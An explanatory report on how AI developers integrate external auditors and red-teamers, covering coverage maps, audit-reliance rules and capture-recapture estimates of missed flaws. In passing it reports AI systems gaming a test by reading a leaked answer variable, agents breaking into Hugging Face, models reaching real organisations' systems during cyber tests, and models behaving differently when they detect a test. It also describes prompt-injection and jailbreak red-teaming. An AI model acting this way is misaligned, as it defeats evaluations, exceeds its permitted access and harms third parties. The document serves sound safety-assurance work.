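# Integrating external AI auditors and red-teamers into a developer's existing evaluation processes

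## What developers test themselves, and whom they bring in

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release to find out whether the models can do something dangerous and whether their safeguards work. They do most of this work in-house. A developer's internal evaluation process consists of the tests, reviews and decision meetings it runs with its own staff before and after it uses or releases a model. Several of the largest developers also bring in external assessors, people or organizations they do not employ, to test the models or check the company's practices. Fitting these outsiders into the process is difficult because they usually arrive after the company has chosen which risks to test, written the tests and planned the release.

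### The internal process, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two core stages that developers' evaluations share. A capability assessment tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and a mitigation assessment tests whether they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers also do a good deal of work around these two stages, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on September 3, gives an unusually full example.

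A developer first chooses which risks to test for and sets thresholds for them. It is unlikely to test later for a risk it leaves out at this stage. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It counts as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human.

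To build a test, developers have to guess what holds an attacker back. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill. So for one test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and planted errors in them to make 156 questions. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI thinks models may soon score too high on this test for it to distinguish between them. It has also retired a protein-binding test in which some checkpoints (versions of the model saved partway through training) worked out a supposedly hidden fact from a variable with "single_true" in its name.

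Developers then assess the model's capabilities, often using a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. In biology, Astra passed the threshold on three of four High tests and on none of the four current Critical ones, and OpenAI classed it as High. In cybersecurity, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data, so its staff built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Its experts also had Astra attack a hardened web browser. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours on a build that lacked some protections, and another on the official release 12 hours later. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. These assessments involve a lot of judgement. For three of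 the new biology tests, OpenAI set the thresholds partly by asking 14 outside experts, and it treats every score as a lower bound.

For the mitigation assessment, OpenAI measured how often Astra resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's prompts. In the internal red-teaming that informs this assessment, automated attackers look for new jailbreaks, and staff rerun those from earlier rounds to check whether the fixes still work.

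All of this went into an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary that left out the details that could help an attacker.

Public release is no longer the only decision point. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI has since required Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them widely. An assessor who arrives at the public launch is too late for that decision about internal use.

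### Who the outsiders are

People use "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect what a developer can expect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Red-teaming means attacking a model or safeguard to find failures. A developer therefore can't conclude that a safeguard is sound because a red team found no failures, and an auditor can report little without an agreed standard to check against.

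Outside testing was looser before 2025. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where one speaker complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI's representative listed three kinds of outside work at the time: a red-teaming network, assessments by specialists, and support for independent research.

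The outsiders closest to the developer's own team are red-teamers and experts hired for one domain. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, ran 1,810 selected attacks against Astra, each hiding malicious instructions in material that the model would read while working. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biologists that tried out its own weapons scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much the answers would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this "probing" from red-teaming because the experts were judging the model's ability, not trying to break a safeguard. Both kinds of outsiders produce attacks, ratings and comments mainly for the developer's safety team.

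Specialist evaluation organisations bring their own tests and usually draw their own conclusions. METR measures how well models work autonomously, Apollo Research looks for scheming, SecureBio covers biology and Irregular covers cybersecurity. They report to the developer, which may quote them in its system card, and often to the public. Their results do not always match the developer's. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, as described above, gave Astra up to 64 sub-agents and more than a day and a half, and watched it break into a hardened browser. The findings may differ only because the two teams used different budgets and different definitions of "hardened". Still, anyone who had read only Irregular's result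 would have underrated the model.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar technical work on behalf of a state. UK AISI tested how much Astra can work out without writing down its reasoning, because safety monitors read that reasoning. Astra could solve maths problems about 31 minutes long half the time, while the equivalent length for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. UK AISI said that its testing time was short, that it had not completed its tests of Astra acting as an agent, and that it made no claim about whether monitors could catch the model overall.

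Compliance auditors write mainly for people who cannot see the evidence themselves, such as boards, regulators, insurers and customers. Such auditors are still rare in AI. Brundage and colleagues found that full auditing as they define it, with deep access to confidential information, did not exist as of December 2025. However, they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. New legal audit requirements may change how many auditors there are.

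Incident investigators start from a failure and trace its causes. After the Hugging Face breach, METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published its report in August 2026. Such reports serve the victim and the public as much as the developer, and investigators need logs and internal records more than they need a model to test.

### Why they arrive late

Part of the reason is technical, since many internal tests run only on internal tools. One of OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement asks a model to find 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, and another asks it to write code for OpenAI's own hardware. Outsiders can't run these tests on their own systems. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organizations outside the big labs have the infrastructure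 for these experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results, and changed the training procedure on their advice.

SecureBio asks to test a version as close as possible to the one users will get, with the same tools and safeguards, but that version is ready only shortly before launch. External testing therefore falls in the busiest weeks of the schedule. For Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary. Reviews of test design require documents but no finished model, so developers can arrange them earlier. The Frontier Model Forum considers these reviews most valuable early, when a developer can still change the design.

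Developers tend to make their decisions before they contract with outside assessors, and an assessor brought in after the launch plan is fixed mostly has to work within it. Brundage and colleagues describe custom agreements, rarely visible to the public, that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Participation is voluntary, and NPR reported that no law required it.

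### Three ways it goes wrong

Duplication means repeating tests without learning more. OpenAI's own tests of Astra included one on virology troubleshooting. SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test on the same model and reported 57.8%, the highest score it had seen. OpenAI was treating Astra as High in biology anyway, so a second high virology score seems unlikely to have changed any decision. SecureBio's other work looks more useful. It had Astra rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance. Repeating a test can be worth paying for, especially when a result is surprising or close to a threshold, but someone has to decide that in advance.

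Access problems arise when assessors cannot see what they need to answer their question. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration and so could not confirm that the fix worked, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word. That is a little strong, since OpenAI also cited its own external red-teaming campaigns, but the public learned of those results through OpenAI too.

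Management problems are duller but can do more damage. They arise when nobody owns the work, no time is set aside for it, or there is no way to get a question or finding to the right person. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside partner, had left the test systems connected to the internet. This is only one party's account, but if it is right, the missing piece was someone whose job was to confirm a network setting with the other company, rather than an advanced safety technique.

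### The danger of fitting in too well

The obvious remedies for all three problems would bring outside assessors closer to the developer. Assessors would see earlier results, get employee-like access, and have a contact inside the company who removes obstacles for them. Each step would make their work better informed but also give them more to lose by annoying the company.

Some of the pressure on outside assessors is contractual, and some is commercial. OpenAI pays its assessors or gives them free use of its models, never on condition of a particular result, but it also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Accenture, which is due to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR quotes METR's own disclosure that early access and subsidised computing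 encourage "a cordial relationship" with them.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case of excessive self-certification and deference, and Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Too much distance between evaluator and developer can also cause problems, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5. SecureBio tries to take a middle position. It asks for versions of the model without safeguards, but it chooses its own methods, keeps some test questions from everyone outside the organisation, and lets developers request redactions of confidential business information but not of unfavourable results.

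Such rules can do little about personal ties, because the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met the people they assess.

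## Dividing the work between internal and external teams

When a developer brings in external assessors, someone has to choose which of the company's results they will check and what they will test from scratch. The assessors have few days, so repeating the company's tests leaves them less time to look for something it missed. If the company makes this choice alone, it may unintentionally steer them towards the results it is proudest of.

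To divide the work, the developer first lists its safety claims and draws up a coverage map, a table showing who has tested each claim, how, and with what result. It then rates each internal test by how much depends on the result and how much judgement went into it. For each test, the assessor chooses whether to accept the result, review the evidence behind it, reperform the test (run it again independently) or test something new. Most of this procedure comes from financial and internal audit, where auditors have worked on the same problem for decades.

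### Drawing the coverage map

The list should start from claims, because a list of tests can't show what nobody has tested. A claim such as "this model can't help anyone build a biological weapon" depends on several smaller ones, and each needs its own row. The test questions have to measure the skills that hold an attacker back. The testers have to get the best performance out of the model. If the claim depends on safeguards, users have to get the same safeguards that the testers attacked.

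Internal auditors, who check a company's controls for its board, call such a table an assurance map. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) suggests a matrix that records each risk, its relative importance, the key controls against it, and which of those controls someone has already reviewed. PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* advises companies to list everyone inside and outside the company who provides assurance, then match their work to the risks. It adds that a complete inventory may be impractical in a complex organisation, and that the map needs only enough detail to guide decisions. A few pages would probably be enough for one model release.

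Part of a map for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Claim | Developer's evidence | If the result is wrong | Judgement involved | Outsiders' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold for automating AI research | 47% on 150 tasks; the threshold is 50% | The company leaves out safeguards it needs | High: staff chose the tasks and the threshold | Reperform |
| Safeguards stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon | 2% of known jailbreaks work | The public gets dangerous help | High: staff chose the attacks | Try new attacks |
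| The model's laboratory plans contain serious errors | Grades from six biologists | Limited harm: four other tests cover the same skill | High: graders had to interpret the plans | Review the evidence |
| The model is above the "High" threshold in biology | 80% on a multiple-choice test; the threshold is 40% | The company adds safeguards it didn't need | Low: the test has a fixed answer key | Accept |
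| Users will get the same safeguards that the testers attacked | None | Every safeguard result describes the wrong system | Not applicable | Design a new test |

The last row is the best reason to draw the map, because nobody would have found that gap by going through the company's tests one at a time. UK AISI's unanswered question about the GPT-5.5 fix belongs in a row like this one. The map also shows where two outside bodies are about to test the same thing.

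The developer assesses a test's consequence by asking which decision would change if the result were wrong. It assesses how much judgement the test involves by counting the choices that a competent colleague might have made differently, such as the tasks, prompts, computing budget, grading and threshold. For example, running a multiple-choice test with an answer key takes little judgement, but OpenAI needed a lot when it set a threshold in biology partly on experts' advice.

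External teams should spend more time checking results that put a model below a danger threshold than results that put it above. A result that is wrongly above the threshold wastes the company's time and money, but one that is wrongly below leads the company to leave out safeguards the model needs. Testers can also easily get a score that is too low by using poor prompts or stopping too early.

### Which outside work calls for repetition

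In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' association sorts outside work into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor works within the developer's framework, examining how the developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In one of the Forum's examples, a developer tests a model on the laboratory skills that experts consider the bottleneck to making a biological weapon, and an outsider checks whether the questions measure those skills and are suitably difficult. In another, experts check whether the evidence shows that training has reduced harmful outputs to an acceptable level.

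Robustness means that the assessor examines the same safety claims using different methods of its choice. METR's autonomy tests and red-teaming both fall into this category. The Forum suggests giving red-teamers a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste effort rediscovering them, though there are also reasons not to tell some testers what others have found.

Supplementation adds skills or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist might be brought in to help design a test rather than to judge a claim, or a contractor might add capacity in a busy period.

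Only confirmation calls for repeating a test, and replication is one of three kinds of confirmation that the Forum describes. The other two are methodology review, in which an assessor studies the design of a test without running it, and holistic review, in which an assessor follows the argument from the results to the safety conclusion. Each catches different mistakes. People who rerun a test find coding errors, biased scoring, and results that depend on small changes in wording or on the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, but they won't necessarily notice that the test measures the wrong thing. A methodology reviewer might notice that a hacking exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than real attacking skill, but can't see a bug that only appears when the test runs. A holistic reviewer looks for bad inferences, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence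 of safety, but relies on documents that may not describe the system accurately.

Replication also takes substantial resources. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to get. Some tests depend on company secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't safely share. The Forum reports that assessors therefore more commonly replicate only results that raise concerns because they are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It gives the example of a model that falls narrowly below the threshold for autonomous AI research.

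This advice is sensible, but its use of thresholds needs care. The Forum thinks that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near or above one might also need robustness work. Developers usually rely on their own tests to show that a model is far from a threshold. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, outsiders will do the least work where the company has made its worst mistake. At least one outside test in each serious risk area should therefore use a different method from the developer's, even if the internal score looks safe.

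### Producing evidence and reviewing it

The Forum's functions describe what outside work is for, but the distinction between producing new evidence and reviewing someone else's is more useful for deciding whom to hire. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis", and complains that people writing about AI auditing constantly conflate them. He counts attacks on a company's computer security and the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and UK AISI as fact generation, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as evidence analysis.

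The two distinctions do not coincide. Replication is a form of confirmation, but it produces new facts and requires someone who can run the test. Methodology and holistic reviews produce no new measurements and require someone who is good at finding flaws in an argument. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation gains much by doing both kinds of work, because the skills differ and a single test result is usually several steps removed from the overall conclusion. He sees little benefit, for instance, in the same organisation red-teaming a company's security and judging its overall risk.

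Having the same assessor run tests and review the developer's work can have advantages. Someone who has run tests knows how they go wrong, and will read another team's results with more suspicion. A developer that hires two bodies also has to make sure that the reviewer hears what the tester found. Still, a contract should at least specify which of the two jobs each assessor is doing, because an organisation that runs its own cybersecurity test hasn't endorsed the developer's argument that the model is safe to release.

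Shlegeris also expects that third parties should generate only a small part of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, and that the company should report the rest. If he is right, nobody can avoid reliance, which means using another team's work as evidence after checking that it deserves to be used. Teams therefore need to decide how much checking is enough.

### How auditors decide what to rely on

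Financial auditors face this question whenever a company has its own internal auditors. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards for use around the world, heard conflicting complaints about its old rule. Some people thought its standards didn't reflect how external auditors should draw on what internal auditors know, while others thought external auditors were relying on internal auditors too much (IAASB, 2010).

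The board's answer was the IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). A British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 610* (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council, remains current. Under ISA 610, an external auditor who hopes to use internal auditors' work must first establish three things:

- The internal auditors' position in the company, and its policies, protect their objectivity.
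- They are competent.
- They work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

If any of these is missing, the external auditor may not use the work. Neither competence nor objectivity can make up for weakness in the other.

Even when the internal auditors pass, the external auditor has to do more of the work directly as the judgement involved and the risk of a serious misstatement increase. The external auditor may leave internal auditors to watch a stock count or trace transactions through a system, but not to judge a significant accounting estimate. The external auditor must also read the internal reports, check that the conclusions follow from the work, and reperform some of it. Reperformance isn't needed in every area, and the IAASB expects auditors to concentrate it where judgement and risk are highest. The external auditor alone is responsible for the final opinion,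 whatever internal work they rely on.

The American rule, AS 2605, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. An older version, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, gives examples of when internal work could replace the auditor's own tests. For large amounts that are risky or subjective, such as those involving major accounting estimates, it could never do so entirely. For smaller, low-risk amounts, such as prepaid assets, the auditor could consider the internal auditors' work and decide to run no direct test. That is the closest precedent for the "accept" entry in the coverage map. The general principle, set out in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, is that evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get through someone else.

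Internal teams can also rely on the work of external ones. The IIA's Standard 9.5 requires a company's head of internal audit to coordinate with everyone else who provides assurance, and to consider relying on their work, in order to reduce duplication and expose gaps. The head of internal audit must document the basis for any reliance, remains responsible for the conclusions, and must raise serious coordination problems with senior management and, if necessary, the board. An AI developer could adopt this standard almost unchanged. One person would then be responsible for the coverage map and could go to senior management or, if necessary, the board when a product team refused to share its results.

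Three details of ISA 610 are especially useful for AI testing. One is that an auditor who can't re-examine the items the internal auditors examined may examine similar ones instead, and this still counts as reperformance. In AI testing, that means either rerunning the developer's questions or writing new ones of the same kind. Rerunning the original questions is better for finding bugs and scoring mistakes. New questions can show that a score depended on the original ones, perhaps because those had leaked into the training data.

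New questions also add noise. In the coverage map, the imaginary model scored 47% on 150 AI-research tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of that score is the square root of 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 150, or about 4.1 percentage points. If an assessor writes 150 similar tasks, chance alone could put the two scores 11 points apart, so a result of 55% wouldn't prove that the developer had made a mistake. Estimating the score to within 3 points, the distance to the threshold, would take more than 1,000 tasks. The two sides should agree beforehand how large a gap counts as a disagreement. When a model is this close to the threshold, it may be cheaper for the company to assume that the model has crossed it and add the safeguards.

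Audit rules also cover "direct assistance", in which internal auditors carry out procedures under the external auditor's supervision. Some countries forbid this. Where they allow it, the company must agree in writing not to interfere, and the external auditor must check some of the work against the underlying evidence. In the IAASB's example of unpaid customer bills, an internal auditor may check how overdue the bills are, but the external auditor must judge whether the company has set aside enough for those that customers will never pay. Direct assistance could help with AI tests that run only on a developer's own systems. The developer's engineers would run the model as the assessor instructed and hand over the complete record, and the assessor would grade the results. But under the audit rules, internal auditors may not provide direct assistance with work they have already done and reported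 to management, so the people who ran the original test shouldn't rerun it.

Outsiders may be too easy on work they previously did for the company. An audit firm runs this risk if it provides internal audit services and then uses the results in its own audit. So does a specialist who helped a developer design a biology test and is then asked to confirm that the test is sound. Specialists can usefully supplement a developer's work or confirm it, but the same specialist shouldn't do both on the same test.

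### Whether reliance saves time or money

Research on financial audit gives only moderate support to the idea that relying on insiders saves money. Mat Zain, Zaman and Mohamed (2015), in *The effect of internal audit function*, matched survey answers from external auditors with answers from internal auditors. Fees were lower where external auditors relied on internal work, but higher at companies with better internal audit functions, which may mean that companies that care about control buy more of both. Consistent with this, *Internal audit and audit fees*, a study of the 300 largest public companies in its market, found that companies used internal and external audit as complements, but it recorded only whether a company had internal auditors, not whether anyone relied on them.

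*External auditors' reliance on the internal audit functions and audit fees* (2022), a questionnaire study, found that reliance had no significant direct effect on fees but a significant indirect one, because external auditors who relied more on internal auditors worked fewer hours. Using work that the internal auditors had already finished reduced fees more than having them assist directly.

*The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* used working papers from one of the Big Four accounting firms rather than surveys, which depend on what people remember and choose to report. It adjusted for the risk that each auditor had assessed. When external auditors relied more on internal audit, they moved work from the end of the financial year to earlier months, but the amount and kind of work didn't change significantly. For AI developers, this earlier timing might be more valuable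 than a reduction in work. An external assessor who can review finished internal tests in advance has more time for the final model in the busy weeks before a launch.

A developer can't use these studies to estimate what share of an assessment budget it would save, since AI testing has different costs and no standard fee. Nobody seems to know, either, whether the cheaper audits miss more problems or how many more, which could outweigh the savings. *Reliance on the internal auditors' work* repeats an earlier finding of "a paucity of research" on how reliance affects the quality of the external audit.

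### Where the comparison with audit breaks down

Financial auditors commonly have a legal right to see a company's books and accounting standards to check them against. AI assessors often have neither. They see what their contract allows, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with them as nascent. The Frontier Model Forum says that without technical standards for testing, assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results.

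This makes every entry in the last column of the map less reliable. An assessor might plan to review the evidence behind a test and then find that the company won't release it. Or the company might release it, but the two sides disagree about whether six graders were enough and have no standard to settle the question. The sensible response to missing evidence is to mark the claim as unchecked. Under time pressure, people will be tempted to mark it as accepted, and readers of the final report couldn't tell that the evidence was never reviewed.

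The internal team is a bigger problem for the analogy with financial auditing. ISA 610 covers internal auditors, and most people who check things inside a company aren't internal auditors. The IAASB says that staff with operational or managerial duties would ordinarily face threats to their objectivity that disqualify them from being treated as internal auditors. An external auditor treats their checks as part of the company's controls and has to test whether those controls work. The IIA is stricter in its comments on AS 2605, where it calls complete independence from management, with a direct line to the governing body, the defining characteristic of internal audit.

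Many AI evaluation teams would probably fail that standard. If the people who test a model also help build its safeguards, or answer to the managers who want to release it, then under ISA 610 a financial auditor couldn't rely on their work as internal audit, even though they may well be the most competent testers of that model.

If the rule were applied literally, AI assessors would have to either test nearly everything themselves, which they lack the time and access to do, or conclude very little. A reasonable compromise is to keep audit's priorities, so that assessors do more of the work themselves where judgement and consequences are greater, and always redo some of the company's tests. But they should accept far fewer results unchecked than auditors do. They might accept a result only when an error wouldn't change any decision, or when the result goes against the company's interest. Their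 report should name the results they relied on. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose depend partly on this reliance, because auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them.

A developer can also justify more reliance on its internal work by reorganising its staff. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that internal staff may carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that run the tests and build the safeguards. If those staff also reported to the board and followed written procedures, they would come much closer to what auditors call an internal audit function.

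### A worked example

Suppose a developer has run 12 internal tests and its assessor has 60 person-days. Reperforming a test takes 4 days, and reviewing the evidence behind one takes 1 day. Reperforming all 12 tests would take 48 days and leave 12 days for new work.

A selective plan might rerun 3 tests, review the evidence for 6 and accept 3. The reruns take 12 days and the reviews take 6, which leaves 42 days for new work. If a new test takes 6 days to design and run, the selective plan leaves time for seven new tests, while the full rerun leaves time for two. The 42-day figure is slightly too high, because someone has to read enough about each test to sort it. At a quarter of a day per test, sorting takes 3 days and leaves 39.

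The drawback of the selective plan is that no outsider reruns nine of the 12 tests. Suppose that one result is wrong because of a scoring bug that only a rerun would reveal. If the bug is equally likely to be in any test, an assessor who reruns three will miss it 75% of the time. The three accepted results carry more risk, because even an error that is plain from the documents would go uncaught. Choosing the reruns by consequence doesn't make a bug easier to find, but it makes an undiscovered bug more likely to be in a result where an error would do less harm.

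Although it means waiting for new evidence, the selective plan seems better to me for most releases than it may sound, because a new test can expose a mistaken conclusion as well as a faulty number.

A full rerun makes more sense when the assessor's job is to certify the published numbers, or when the developer has new testing software or a record of mistakes.

The assessor should choose which three tests to rerun, and only after the developer has finalised its results. Otherwise, the internal team could take care over those three and neglect the rest. Under ISA 610, the external auditor makes all the significant judgements, and internal auditors may not help decide on unannounced checks.

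The order of the work also matters. If one of the three reruns contradicts the developer's result, there is less reason to rely on the other nine, and the IAASB requires auditors to reconsider their reliance as they learn more. Reperforming the other nine would take 36 days. If the assessor has already spent 6 days on reviews, that leaves only 6 days for new work. If the reruns come before the reviews, the assessor can switch to reperforming everything and still have 12 days left, the same as under the full rerun. The IIA suggests that audit plans reserve a percentage of hours for contingencies and list the work that would come next with more resources. Here, that means leaving most of the 42 days uncommitted until the three reruns are finished.

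## Briefing outsiders or letting them test blind

Once a developer has decided what outsiders should test, it has to decide how much to tell them. It can brief them on what its own team found, or have them test blind, without knowing any of those findings. Briefed testers don't spend their few days rediscovering known problems. Blind testers will repeat some work, but a problem that two teams find separately is much harder to dismiss, and the developer can use the number of problems both teams found to estimate how many both missed.

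"Blind" here means not knowing the earlier findings, however much access the tester has. A red-teamer can have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, documents on the safeguards and an engineer to answer questions, and still not know which attacks worked last month.

### What each choice costs

Briefing makes the most sense when time is short, as it was for SecureBio's tests of Astra. Outsiders also find more when they know the system. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, said that understanding a product well helps testers understand its potential harms. Some jobs can't be done blind, such as checking a fix, because the tester has to know what the problem was.

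However, outsiders who read a list of findings also learn where the company thinks the risk is. If the list contains 30 jailbreaks based on role-play, they may look for another one and never try a different kind of attack. The coverage map can have the same effect, because testers filling its gaps may not ask whether it has the right rows. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told the same workshop that outsiders can bring more breadth and independence. A thorough briefing puts some of that at risk. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, argued that red-teaming works better the more closely it resembles real use. Blind testing is more realistic in this respect, because most real attackers haven't read the internal team's notes.

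For reperformance, a partial blind has almost no downside, because an assessor who reruns a test needs the questions and scoring rules but not the developer's score. If a grader knows that the imaginary model scored 47% against a threshold of 50%, they also know how a few doubtful answers would have to be graded to put it on either side of the threshold. The developer can withhold its score until the assessor has submitted one.

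### Blind first, then briefed

A developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by splitting the engagement into a blind phase and a briefed one. The blind phase has to come first, since testers can't forget a briefing. Software inspectors, who read documents and code to find defects, have long worked in this order. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes inspections in which each person searched alone before the group met.

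For an AI model, the procedure might go like this:

1. The internal team finalises a dated list of its findings, and both sides agree on what counts as one problem.
2. The outsiders test the same version of the model without seeing the list, then submit their own.
3. One person from each side compares the lists and marks the matches.
4. The developer hands over its list and coverage map, and the outsiders spend the remaining time on gaps, variations on known attacks, and fixes.

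In a ten-day engagement, three or four blind days seems reasonable. If the engagement lasts only four days, it may be better to brief half the outsiders at the start and keep the other half blind, provided the two groups don't share notes.

The briefed phase can include joint sessions of attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team), which security specialists call purple teaming. The attackers announce a technique and try it while the defenders watch their monitoring systems. If the defenders miss the attack, both sides work out why, change the defence and try again. With an AI model, the red-teamer would send a jailbreak while the developer's engineers checked whether the model refused, whether a filter blocked the answer, and whether anyone received an alert. A blind tester might see only that the attack was stopped, without learning that two of the three defences had failed.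 But these sessions are poor evidence of how the defences would perform against a surprise attack, because the defenders know which technique to expect.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second sample and counting the marks. If many animals in the second sample have marks, the population is probably small. Fewster (2015) explains that researchers can use the animals they catch to estimate how often they miss one, and therefore how many they never saw.

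The same method works for flaws. Suppose the internal team finds 40 problems, the outsiders find 25 without a briefing, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the 40 known problems, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all the problems there are, then their 25 findings imply a total of 100. The general formula is

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 is the number of internal findings, n2 the number of external findings, and m the number in common.

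*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) uses probabilities to derive the formula for estimating the total number of problems from two teams' findings. If there are N problems and the teams have chances p1 and p2 of finding each one, they should find N × p1 and N × p2 problems. If they search independently, they should have N × p1 × p2 problems in common. Multiplying the two teams' totals and dividing by the number in common gives N.

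The two teams know of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different problems, so about 45 remain unseen. The simple formula tends to come out too high when the overlap is small, and biologists often use Chapman's correction:

(n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 26 / 11 − 1 ≈ 96

That makes about 41 unseen problems, but the uncertainty matters much more than the correction. The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 18, so the 95% interval is roughly 60 to 132 problems in total, or 5 to 77 unseen. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates for this reason. A developer that reported "about 45 unseen problems" without the interval would greatly overstate what it knew.

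### How the assumptions fail with AI models

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The formula also assumes that the teams search independently, that every problem is equally easy to find, and that the set of problems stays fixed. AI testing can violate all of these assumptions.

Briefing the outsiders breaks independence. If they know the internal list and avoid everything on it, the overlap might fall from 10 to 2. The formula then gives 40 × 25 / 2 = 500. That estimate is meaningless, because the outsiders were following instructions and the model didn't get any worse. Only findings from the blind phase belong in the calculation.

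Blind teams may not be independent either. They read the same published jailbreaks, may use the same automated attack tools, and may have worked together on the previous model. All of this increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits what any combination of tests can reveal. Two teams could then agree closely and both miss the same dangerous behaviour.

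Unequal difficulty also makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 problems, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy problem and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each team finds 26 problems, including 17 that the other team also finds. The formula gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. Together the teams have found 35, so they would conclude that only about five remain, when the true number is 65.

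If the teams have different specialisms, the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose instead that each team has a 60% chance of finding each problem in its own half of the 100 and a 20% chance of finding each one in the other half. Each team finds 40 on average, with 12 in common, which gives an estimate of 133.

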